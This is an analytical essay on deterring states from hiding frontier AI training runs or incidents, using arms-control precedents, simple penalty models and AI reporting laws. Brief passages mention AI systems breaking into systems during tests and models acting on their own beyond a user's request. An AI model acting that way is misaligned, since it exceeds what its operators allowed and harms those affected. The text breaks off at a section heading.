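A penalty deters only if the state believes that someone will impose it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Governments were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after detection. Even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response.

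His article followed a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960). The study examined four possible consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. Iklé also doubted that restoring the balance would deter anyone, since a state that cheats without being caught gains, and one that is caught ends up where it would have been without cheating. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the model, this is a response with S = 0. Exposure stops the benefit, but the state keeps what it has already gained,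 so it benefits from concealment at any lag.

If a rival discovered a hidden training run and responded only by training an equally large model, that would be a restorative response. Ending its own notices would be too, unless the violator valued them. To deter, the response has to leave the violator worse off than if it had been honest. For instance, the injured state might cut off chip sales or withdraw from other cooperation that the violator wants. Such measures usually hurt both sides. Iklé wrote that governments must show their determination to make a "double sacrifice", meaning higher defence spending and the risk of more intense military competition.

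The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, examined a similar question in historical cases and listed inaction and accommodation among the possible responses to a violation, alongside sanctions and military action. It also asked whether the violator had cared more about the outcome than the states trying to enforce the agreement did. A government that had staked its economic future on AI might well care more about keeping a secret project than its rival cared about punishing one missing notice.

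AI makes Iklé's problem harder, partly because the evidence may be ambiguous. For example, a new model's score may show that a country has made progress but not that it carried out a training run above the threshold. If only half of all exposures lead to a response, the threatened penalty has to double, from 17b to 34b for a one-year advantage and a 12-month lag.

A rival that acts on weak evidence will sometimes punish honest states. If an honest state has a 20% chance of suffering the penalty, honesty protects it less, and the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 17b to 23b. Third countries may also remain unconvinced. Roberts observed that American claims about treaty violations often failed to persuade allies, but also that some allies must find it easier to dispute evidence than to join in punishment.

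By the time a violation comes out, the injured government may have other priorities. Iklé foresaw that it might not want to endanger "long-term policies" for the sake of "countering an accomplished evasion". In November 2026, trade and chips mattered at least as much as AI safety in US-China relations. A government would find it awkward to disrupt a trade agreement over a two-year-old training run whose model was already obsolete.

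The government that hid the run may also have left office by the time the evidence surfaces. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. If his administration concealed a run in early 2027 and the evidence surfaced more than two years later, his successor would face the consequences, and could blame the previous administration and ask for a fresh start. China has had no limit on presidential terms since 2018, so a Chinese leader who hid a run is more likely to still be in office. A long lag could therefore weaken deterrence more in the United States than in China. Permanent officials and the country would still be affected, but they might not have made the decision.

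It can also be hard to decide whom to blame. If a private company concealed the run from its own government, a penalty would punish officials who had sent the best notice they could. But accepting ignorance as an excuse would give governments a reason not to ask their companies too many questions. An agreement could avoid some of these problems by requiring each state to have a domestic reporting law, enforce it and investigate credible complaints. The injured state would then have to show only that the other government had neglected these duties, not what its leaders knew.

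Daley recommended that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how they will respond to one. His examples of a graduated response include closer inspections and the suspension of mutual market access. An agreed response is easier to carry out than one a government has to invent during a crisis, although the government still has to decide whether a breach occurred.

More extreme threats would not necessarily deter better. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defended a proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which would be enforced by measures ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. The researcher assumed that leaders would see superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival. States that merely notify each other of AI development have agreed to let it continue, so a threat to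 bomb a data centre over a missing notice would be hard to believe.

### Losing credibility

Exposure can hurt a state even if nobody decides to punish it, because a rival that has caught it lying will find its later notices harder to believe. Suppose the state hides a training run, the rival finds out, and a year later one of the state's AI agents accidentally breaks into a hospital in the rival's territory. The state sends a truthful explanation within the hour. The rival's officials have good reason to suspect another lie, just when both sides badly need them to believe the explanation.

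Suppose that credibility is worth c a month to the state, and that exposure destroys it for good. The penalty S is then c/r, and the condition from the first model, with its permanent advantage, becomes

c > b × (1/(p e^(−rL)) − 1)

With p = 0.8 and r = 2%, credibility has to be worth more than 33% of the monthly benefit of concealment if exposure takes three months, 59% if it takes a year and 102% if it takes two years. These conditions are much less demanding than the penalties in the table may suggest, because a lasting loss of trust adds up. If the rival forgives after three years, however, the threshold for exposure after a year rises from 59% to about 115%, so Iklé's point about short memories applies here too.

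This consequence answers part of his objection, because the injured government can stop believing someone without a coalition, sanctions or public proof. It can even do so in secret, based on intelligence it would never publish. Exposure may also lead it to assume the worst about everything it can't see and to speed up its own AI programme. Daley's case for mutual warning depends on consequences of this kind, because it requires that a government gain less from concealment than it would lose from the emergency mobilisation that concealment might provoke.

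But the prospect of exposure deters a state less when it has little credibility to lose. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel while each distrusted the other, so a false notice in the first year would put little trust at risk. Each state would have more to lose as later evidence confirmed more of its notices. A state may also expect its rival to judge its notices on each subject separately, and so to keep believing its incident warnings even after catching it in a lie about training runs.

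### What exposure costs a company

Companies already face legal penalties for some false or missing reports to regulators. The European Union's AI Act has the highest fines of the three main laws. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed fines against developers of general-purpose models that breach their duties or give incorrect or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information.

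California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Brookings. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline. CIO Dive reports that incidents covered by the act could include theft of a model and a model acting on its own beyond a user's request.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
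|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that passes 10²⁵ operations in training | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Without undue delay | As above |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

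Legislators in both American states reduced the fines before the laws reached their present form. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists a cut from an original maximum of $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York first set its limits at $10 million and $30 million. The heavier duties in both states fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

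Under the model, that would deter little. With a one-year advantage, a 12-month lag and an 80% chance of exposure, a single fine of $1 million would outweigh the benefit of concealment only if the secret were worth less than about $59,000 a month to the company. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, which would outweigh a benefit of up to about €35 million a month. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but several violations can bring several fines. Lost customers and closer scrutiny could easily cost a company more than the American fines do.

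The American laws also leave gaps where a rival state would most want information. Neither requires a developer to report the size of a training run as such. SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. However, these summaries are confidential, and the text that the law firm Sidley reproduces exempts them and the incident reports from California's public records law. They could help the American government send an accurate notice if California passed them on, but a foreign government couldn't use them to check one.

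No published agreement between states attaches a comparable penalty to a false or missing AI notification. Domestic fines could fill a small part of that gap. After an exposure, a government that had fined the company responsible could cite the fine as evidence of its own good faith, though a $1 million fine might not persuade a rival.

### Why silence is easier to excuse

A government that sends a false notice has made a specific claim. If later evidence contradicts that claim, the government can say the company misled it or the measurements were wrong, but it can't say it overlooked the event. A government that sent nothing has more excuses. It can say it didn't know of the run, thought the run fell below the threshold, or was about to report it.

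If the rival would respond to nine in ten exposed false notices but only four in ten exposed missing ones, the threatened penalty would have to be 19b for a false notice and 42b for a missing one, again with a one-year advantage and a 12-month lag. A missing notice is also less likely to be exposed, because analysts have no stated dates or figures to compare with a released model or a former employee's account, as they do with a false notice.

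The advantage of a false notice over silence is that it may calm a rival that already suspects a training run. If the rival has seen a new data centre fill with chips, for example, a government might report a smaller run than the real one and accept the greater risk of exposure. If the rival suspects nothing, a government that wants to hide a run will usually do better to say nothing.

Equal penalties for false and missing notices would therefore deter silence less. New York applies the same penalty caps to unlawful statements and unreported incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But for the disclosure statements that large developers must file about themselves, a developer owes $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*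 (2026). The sum is trivial for a large company, but because it grows every day, the company still has a reason to file after missing the deadline.

States could copy the daily increase but use a penalty that matters more to them than money, such as a growing number of extra inspections. They could also require regular statements that nothing notifiable has happened. A state that hid a run would then have to lie, and would lose the excuses it could have made for staying silent.

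### When penalties discourage openness

Most of the ways concealment is discovered depend partly on the party with something to hide. A developer decides whether to sell a model, publish a paper or search its old records. If exposure brings a heavy penalty, the developer and its government have a reason to do less of each.

Anthropic, for instance, found its four break-ins by searching its own test records. If every incident found had carried a large penalty, the company's lawyers might have advised against looking.

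Mistakes in notices raise the same problem. Suppose a government learns that a notice it sent in good faith was false, and expects an 80% chance that the rival will find out in 12 months. The expected penalty for keeping quiet is 0.63S, so the government will lose by correcting the notice unless the penalty for a corrected notice is less than 63% of the full one. This limit falls as exposure becomes less likely, to 16% when the chance is 20%. An amnesty for corrected notices would remove the obstacle, but states might then lie first and correct themselves only when exposure seemed close.

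The danger is smaller for releases. Postponing a penalty by a year reduces its present value by only 21% at a discount rate of 2% a month. A company that delays a model for a year loses sales and lets competitors catch up, and few would accept that to spare their government embarrassment. A government could order them to wait, but it would have to explain the delay to investors and staff, some of whom might talk. Papers are easier to suppress because they bring in little money.

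The penalty for concealing an event can also differ from the penalty for the event itself. According to the Assembly analysis, SB 53 doesn't punish a developer for a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An agreement between states could likewise set no penalty for an incident that a state reports promptly, a moderate penalty for carelessness and a heavy one for deliberate deception. It could also treat destroying records, or refusing to search them after a credible warning, as a breach in itself, so that a company or government would gain no protection by not looking.

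Proving deliberate deception would remain difficult because it is hard to show what a government knew. If the heavy penalty required such proof, it would rarely apply, and a careful violator would make its lies look like mistakes.

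## Late exposure of false declarations in arms control

Governments have lied in arms control, and other states have often found out late. In the four violations described here, credible evidence took between two months and almost fifteen years to emerge, and exposure alone rarely made the violator comply. A fifth case, South Africa, is the main example of late confirmation, because nearly two years of checking supported its declaration.

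| Case | Start of the lag | Later evidence | Lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Construction began in about 1979 | Satellite image, July 1983 | About 4 years | Soviet admission, October 1989 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Treaty took effect, March 1975 | Defector, October 1989 | 14 years 7 months | Russian admission, 1992 |
| North Korea's plutonium | Declaration, 4 May 1992 | Chemical analysis, July 1992 | About 2 months | Denial |
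| South Africa's uranium | Declaration, 30 October 1991 | Inspectors' verdict, 9 September 1993 | 22 months | Confirmation |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Declaration, October 2013 | Samples, December 2014 and January 2015 | About 14 months | Repeated amendments |

Unlike a notification agreement, these treaties banned or limited weapons, but in each case other governments had to decide how far to trust an account they couldn't yet check.

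### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It restricted large radars as well as interceptors, because a radar deep inside a country can help guide the missiles that defend it. Each country could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outward, according to the treaty text quoted in a memo published by the U.S. State Department.

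In about 1979, the Soviet Union began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It faced northeast, toward a border almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The ABM Treaty didn't require Moscow to announce the radar, but when American officials later objected to it, Soviet officials falsely replied that it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

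The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that an American spy satellite detected the radar building in July 1983. The evidence was strong because the rule concerned the radar's location and direction, which a satellite can photograph, and only its purpose could still be disputed.

Some officials in Moscow knew that the explanation was false. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The note, published by George Washington University, also records that the Americans had disputed the many explanations about space they were given.

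The Soviet Union gained almost nothing from the radar, because it stopped construction in October 1987 and never finished it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, James Baker, in September 1989 that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money.

The White House accused Moscow of a violation in January 1984, but a Pentagon-led study of possible responses was still unfinished in 1988. That July, Moscow offered to dismantle the radar but still denied that it violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked the offer to advice President Reagan had just received to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty.

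Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989, more than six years after the satellite had detected the radar. He said the violation had made Washington wary of signing further agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear forces, and the radar was an obstacle to it. Iklé had warned that detection achieves little without a response. In this case, the effective response was to withhold an agreement that Moscow wanted.

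### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1987 the Soviet Union took part in a yearly exchange of information about laboratories and disease outbreaks, but left out its weapons programme.

That programme had expanded just as the treaty was supposed to end it. Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover, did much of the work. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* gives Biopreparat's size as 50,000 people in 52 facilities.

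The programme was nearly exposed in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in 1988.

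The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes. In 1994 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map of where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility on the same day, a pattern that tainted meat could hardly have caused.

By then a defector had already exposed the programme. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. According to The Guardian (2001), he described plans to spread germs from cruise missiles and a form of plague that could survive in the air. He also said that for a long time he had not known his work violated the treaty. So even the head of an institute may be slow to realise that his work is evidence of a breach.

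The British and American governments kept what they had learned secret and pressed Gorbachev in private. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes how Soviet leaders debated the cover-up and rebuffed the protests. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but the Soviet government still admitted nothing. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, told President George H. W. Bush in early 1992 that the accusations were true. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research that April.

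The Soviet Union gained more than fourteen years of research that no rival was matching, but its military value is doubtful. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the standard history, quotes the historians' finding that nobody completed the planned germ-filled bomblets for the SS-18 missile. The historians also couldn't establish whom the weapons were meant for.

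Russia agreed in September 1992 to mutual visits with the United States and Britain, but these ended within a few years and never included the main military laboratories. Despite the earlier admission, Russian officials later went back to denying that the offensive programme had existed.

### How North Korea's plutonium gave dates

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The members it bars must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects it. North Korea joined in December 1985 but did not submit its first declaration until 4 May 1992. It reported separating about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990.

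Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. Reprocessing plants extract it by dissolving the used fuel and separating the plutonium chemically. The extracted plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years.

Purification removes the americium that has already built up, so the plutonium starts with almost none. After that, the amount of americium depends only on how much time has passed. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is

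t = ln(1 + R) / λ

where λ is the decay rate, ln 2 ÷ 14.3, or 0.048 a year. (The americium decays too, but so slowly that it makes little difference over a few years.) A sample purified one year earlier has about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241. After two years it has about 10, and after three about 16.

Because the method uses a ratio, it needs only a trace of material. Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians had handled newly purified plutonium. Albright (1994) reported in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that the results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

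The method can give a wrong date. An equal mixture of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 has almost the same ratio as plutonium from 1990, so inspectors need several samples. If purification leaves some americium behind, the plutonium looks older than it is. The date also doesn't show how much plutonium the plant produced.

Other measurements supported the same conclusion. Plutonium-240 builds up as fuel spends longer in a reactor, and chemical separation doesn't change its share of the plutonium. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should therefore match, but North Korea's did not. North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for part of the mismatch but not for the glove boxes.

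*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992, about two months after the declaration but three years after the earliest hidden operation.

The inspectors still couldn't tell whether North Korea had hidden grams of plutonium or kilograms. Waste at two sites that North Korea hadn't declared might have shown which. Satellite photographs taken over several years showed workers covering one site with earth and landscaping it. At the other, they had piled earth around the lower storey of a building to turn it into a basement. When inspectors visited in September 1992, they saw what looked like a one-storey military building.

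Before inspections began, North Korea's foreign minister had promised that the IAEA could "see anything it likes", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). But when inspectors asked to examine the two waste sites, his government refused. On 12 March 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June.

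Albright reported estimates of 6 to 13 kilograms of hidden plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The estimates were based partly on a shutdown of the reactor for about 70 days in 1989, which could have given operators time to remove at least half the fuel.

The fuel still in the reactor might have shown whether North Korea was telling the truth when it said that fuel had been there since 1986. If it had, rods taken from positions chosen by inspectors should have shown the amount of irradiation expected over that period. But in May 1994 operators unloaded the reactor quickly and did not let inspectors select any rods. The rods still existed afterwards, but nobody outside the plant could tell where in the reactor each had been, so they could no longer be used to check the claim.

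Punishing North Korea proved difficult. China and Japan opposed sanctions, and the IAEA suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two new reactors and fuel oil. The freeze lasted about eight years. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

### How inspectors judged South Africa's inventory

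South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA on 30 October. It didn't mention that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them just before its inspection agreement took effect. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later argued that South Africa had no duty to disclose the bombs because the treaty covered existing material and facilities, not past weapons programmes (Stumpf 1995).

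The inspectors' main question was whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in the bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope in part of the uranium and leaves behind a larger amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. Since the plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235, the amounts going in and coming out must balance:

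F × x_F = H × x_H + L × x_L + T × x_T

Here F is the natural uranium that went in, H the highly enriched product, L the low-enriched product and T the tails. Each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. Inspectors can use the other terms to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have made, then compare that amount with the declaration.

The tails were the weak point because plant managers had thought them nearly worthless and measured them carelessly. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives about 371,000 kilograms of tails with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%, plus or minus 0.071 percentage points. That margin alone amounts to 263 kilograms of uranium-235, and South Africa quoted twice this figure, 526 kilograms, as the uncertainty.

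Cochran inferred from South African statements that 88 to 105 kilograms were unaccounted for. A simple bomb needs about 55 kilograms by his figures, so the gap could have concealed one, but it was also small enough to come from poor measurement of the tails. The balance couldn't prove that South Africa was honest, because its uncertainty was equivalent to more than nine bombs.

Inspectors therefore asked for operating records well beyond those South Africa had first offered, including the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. They compared these with registers of uranium going in and out, and with records of which parts of the plant had been running. South Africa needed to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) found the records consistent with one another and with the declared output. To hide months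 of production, South Africa would have had to falsify several sets of records consistently.

The team also visited every site it asked to see and took environmental samples. In September 1992 it reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it acknowledged the gap in the balance. Over the following year, inspectors examined thousands more records, along with technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the gap had shrunk substantially and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have made.

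The wording is cautious because inspectors can't prove that nothing is missing. They can only check many places where a false declaration would probably have left mistakes or contradictions. This approach also depended on South Africa's cooperation. It couldn't have cleared North Korea, which supplied few records and refused access.

The uranium declaration held up even though South Africa was still hiding the history of its weapons. At Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, officials told inspectors that the air force used a metal shed as a storeroom and workshop. Stumpf later disclosed that South Africa had built a shed there in 1987 over one of two shafts dug for nuclear tests. The 1992 report didn't mention the shafts. It found no evidence of testing, and South Africa had in fact never carried out a test.

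President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear bombs on 24 March 1993. Inspectors then traced the highly enriched uranium from the weapons through transfer records and concluded that all of it had come back under inspection. They also watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete. The delay in disclosure gave South Africa some time to disarm without public controversy, and no state appears to have suffered from it.

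### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes but shelved them when Syria agreed to disarm. That October, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014, an international operation had removed all the declared chemicals from Syria or destroyed them there.

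The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, set up a team in 2014 to question Syria about gaps in its declaration. That year Syria added several facilities to the declaration, including one that had made the poison ricin. In December 2014 and January 2015, inspectors took samples at a military research centre. Reuters later reported that the samples contained traces of chemicals used to make the nerve agents sarin and VX, which Syria had not declared at that site.

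Syria usually admitted only what inspectors had already found. It amended its chemical weapons declaration at least 17 times, and by 2024 the inspectors had raised 26 issues and settled seven. In one case, Syria said that a production site had never made chemical weapons, although inspectors had evidence that nerve agents had been produced or loaded there.

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, partly because impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. The OPCW had been able to analyse that ingredient because Syria had disclosed it in the honest part of its 2013 declaration.

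Syria kept some capacity for chemical attack but lost most of its stockpile. The United States struck a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia rejected the findings and blocked the renewal of the joint investigation. Syria cooperated fully only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme.

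### What exposure changed

Only the Krasnoyarsk case ended with the violator admitting the breach and fully undoing it. Political change at home played a large part, since Gorbachev wanted a new treaty and was willing to criticise earlier decisions. Yeltsin's admission and Syria's cooperation likewise followed changes of leadership, which meant the new governments could blame the old ones.

Faster exposure didn't lead to better behaviour. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, and the country responded by restricting access. It had hidden something valuable and could offer to freeze its programme in exchange for aid. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had more to gain from giving up an unfinished radar than from keeping it.

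Nobody can count the governments that these cases deterred from cheating, but later violations give little sign of such an effect. Syria made its false declaration two decades after North Korea's became public. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By then Moscow knew from Krasnoyarsk how damaging such a dispute could be. Russia denied the charge, and the treaty ended in 2019.

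The exposures improved inspection. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series by the American national laboratory PNNL, traces how events in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives the IAEA wider access and more information in states that accept it. Later violators may face a higher chance of exposure because of what inspectors learned from earlier ones.

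How much a false declaration harmed other states depended largely on what they had given up in return for it. The United States had shelved air strikes against Syria, and Syrian civilians later died from sarin that the agreement should have eliminated. But the agreement also removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that bombing could hardly have destroyed safely, so relying on it was not clearly a mistake.

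The harm in the other cases was smaller or harder to trace. The Krasnoyarsk radar never went into operation. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and would probably not have resumed making them if it had known about the Soviet programme, though it might have spent more on vaccines and detection. People in Sverdlovsk died because of the secrecy. North Korea's neighbours later faced a nuclear-armed state, but their governments had doubted its declaration almost from the start.

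### Violations that nobody has found

This list, like the list of AI incidents from 2026, omits cases that have stayed hidden. A biological programme with no accident and no defector might still be unknown, and its lag before exposure would be longer than in any of the five cases.

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without discovering its large nuclear weapons programme, even though part of it was at the complex they were inspecting. They uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave them much wider access. Without the war, the programme might have stayed hidden and Iraq might have been counted as another case of successful confirmation.

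### Why AI evidence is easier to destroy

Nuclear work contaminates the places where people do it. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Syria cleared the site and put up a new building, but samples inspectors took there in 2008 still contained particles of processed uranium. North Korea also struggled to remove every speck of plutonium from its glove boxes, and the plutonium-241 in those specks kept decaying at a known rate.

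An AI training run leaves nothing comparable. Once it ends, the chips can do other work, and they carry little trace of what they computed before. The main records are files, such as the model's weights, its training data and the logs of the run. Staff can delete or overwrite these files in hours and put false dates on any they keep. Copies may survive in a forgotten backup or with a former employee, and an electricity company may still have its bills, but only if someone kept them.

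South Africa's weapons programme left both kinds of evidence. Workers had melted down the uranium from the bombs, but inspectors could still measure it and compare it with old records. South Africa destroyed the classified documents between 17 and 23 March 1993. Officials also said they had disabled specialised test equipment by destroying its software.

Even with a complete set of AI records, inspectors couldn't do the check they used for the enrichment plant. Uranium that goes into a plant has to come out somewhere, so missing uranium leaves a gap in the balance. A company can copy a model's weights without using up anything an inspector could count. If it deletes one copy in front of inspectors, they can't tell whether another exists.

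## How long a delay still leaves a rival reassured

A late discovery does little harm if the rival can still respond before the hidden work produces an advantage. If a concealed training run would take a year to produce a real advantage, and the rival needs five months to respond, the rival can learn of the run up to seven months late and still respond in time. At the present pace of AI progress, the tolerable delay is probably weeks or months for the internal deployment of a new model. For an incident that two governments must contain together, it is hours or days.

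### The nuclear inspectors' deadline

The IAEA has used this kind of reasoning since the 1970s. Its inspectors look for diversion, in which a state secretly takes plutonium or uranium from its civilian plants to make a weapon. The IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members calls for "timely detection" of diversion, and for deterrence through "the risk of early detection", but doesn't define "timely". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical advisers suggested numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

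The numbers are based on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. In the 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA wrote that the time before detection should roughly match the conversion time, and gave a detection goal for each category of material.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
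| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unused fuel and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These times assume the worst case, in which the state already has enough material for a bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example), has built and tested its secret workshops, and has finished the bomb's other parts. The goals can be longer in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities, because such a state would still have to build those workshops. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides from an American non-proliferation group, gives the example of a standard power reactor, where routine inspections fall from four a year to one after such a conclusion.

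Cochran accepted the shortest conversion time. By his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He objected that the detection goal for the same material is a month, so a state could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice. Even a month is too short for diplomacy. The IAEA's staff would have to write a report for its board, and the board would then have to report to the UN Security Council. In North Korea's case, more than eight months passed between the first inconsistencies in July 1992 and the board's finding of a breach. The slides go further than Cochran and conclude that timely detection is impossible for material in metal form.

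He also showed how preparation can shorten the time from diversion to a bomb. The three-month goal for used fuel allows time to extract the plutonium. But a state that openly runs a large reprocessing plant has already extracted it, and measurement errors at such a plant are big enough to hide the loss of a bomb's worth in about a month. A state without one could build a small secret plant before it diverted anything. Cochran cited an Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimate that such a plant could start work four to six months after construction began and, a week later, have produced enough plutonium for about two bombs.

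Inspectors have often missed even these goals. Patrick Roberts wrote in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA lacks the resources to meet them at hundreds of sites, many of which pose very little risk. He found little evidence that it had ever prevented a diversion in time. The FDD (2017), an American think tank, complained that the IAEA's annual report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their goals. The IAEA has also softened the concept. In 2001 it defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Its 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times but defines detection time as an estimate of the time available, which planners use to decide how often to inspect.

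### A test for a tolerable lag

Cochran's point about diplomacy leads to a general test. Let L be the exposure lag, T the time from the hidden event until it gives its owner a usable advantage, and R the time the rival needs for an effective response. Late exposure is still useful if

L < T − R

If R is at least as long as T, no exposure lag is short enough. This is the case for plutonium metal, where T is about ten days and any serious response takes longer. The rival then has to prevent the event or prepare for it.

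A long delay in detection can still leave a rival enough time to respond if the project is slow. The Krasnoyarsk radar went undetected for about four years, but it was still unfinished after eight, so Washington had at least four years to respond. North Korea's false declaration left too little time, even though inspectors caught it within about two months. The earliest hidden plutonium was already three years old by then, and the IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs only a few weeks to turn separated plutonium into bomb parts.

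The receiving state knows R better than T. It can estimate how long it would take to agree sanctions with allies or expand its own AI programme. To estimate T, it has to guess how quickly a programme it can't see will produce something useful. Much of the preparation may also happen before the notifiable event, as with Cochran's secret plant. A company can build the data centre, collect the data and write the software for using a new model before the training run starts. A cautious government would therefore use the shortest plausible T.

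### How far a hidden programme gets in the meantime

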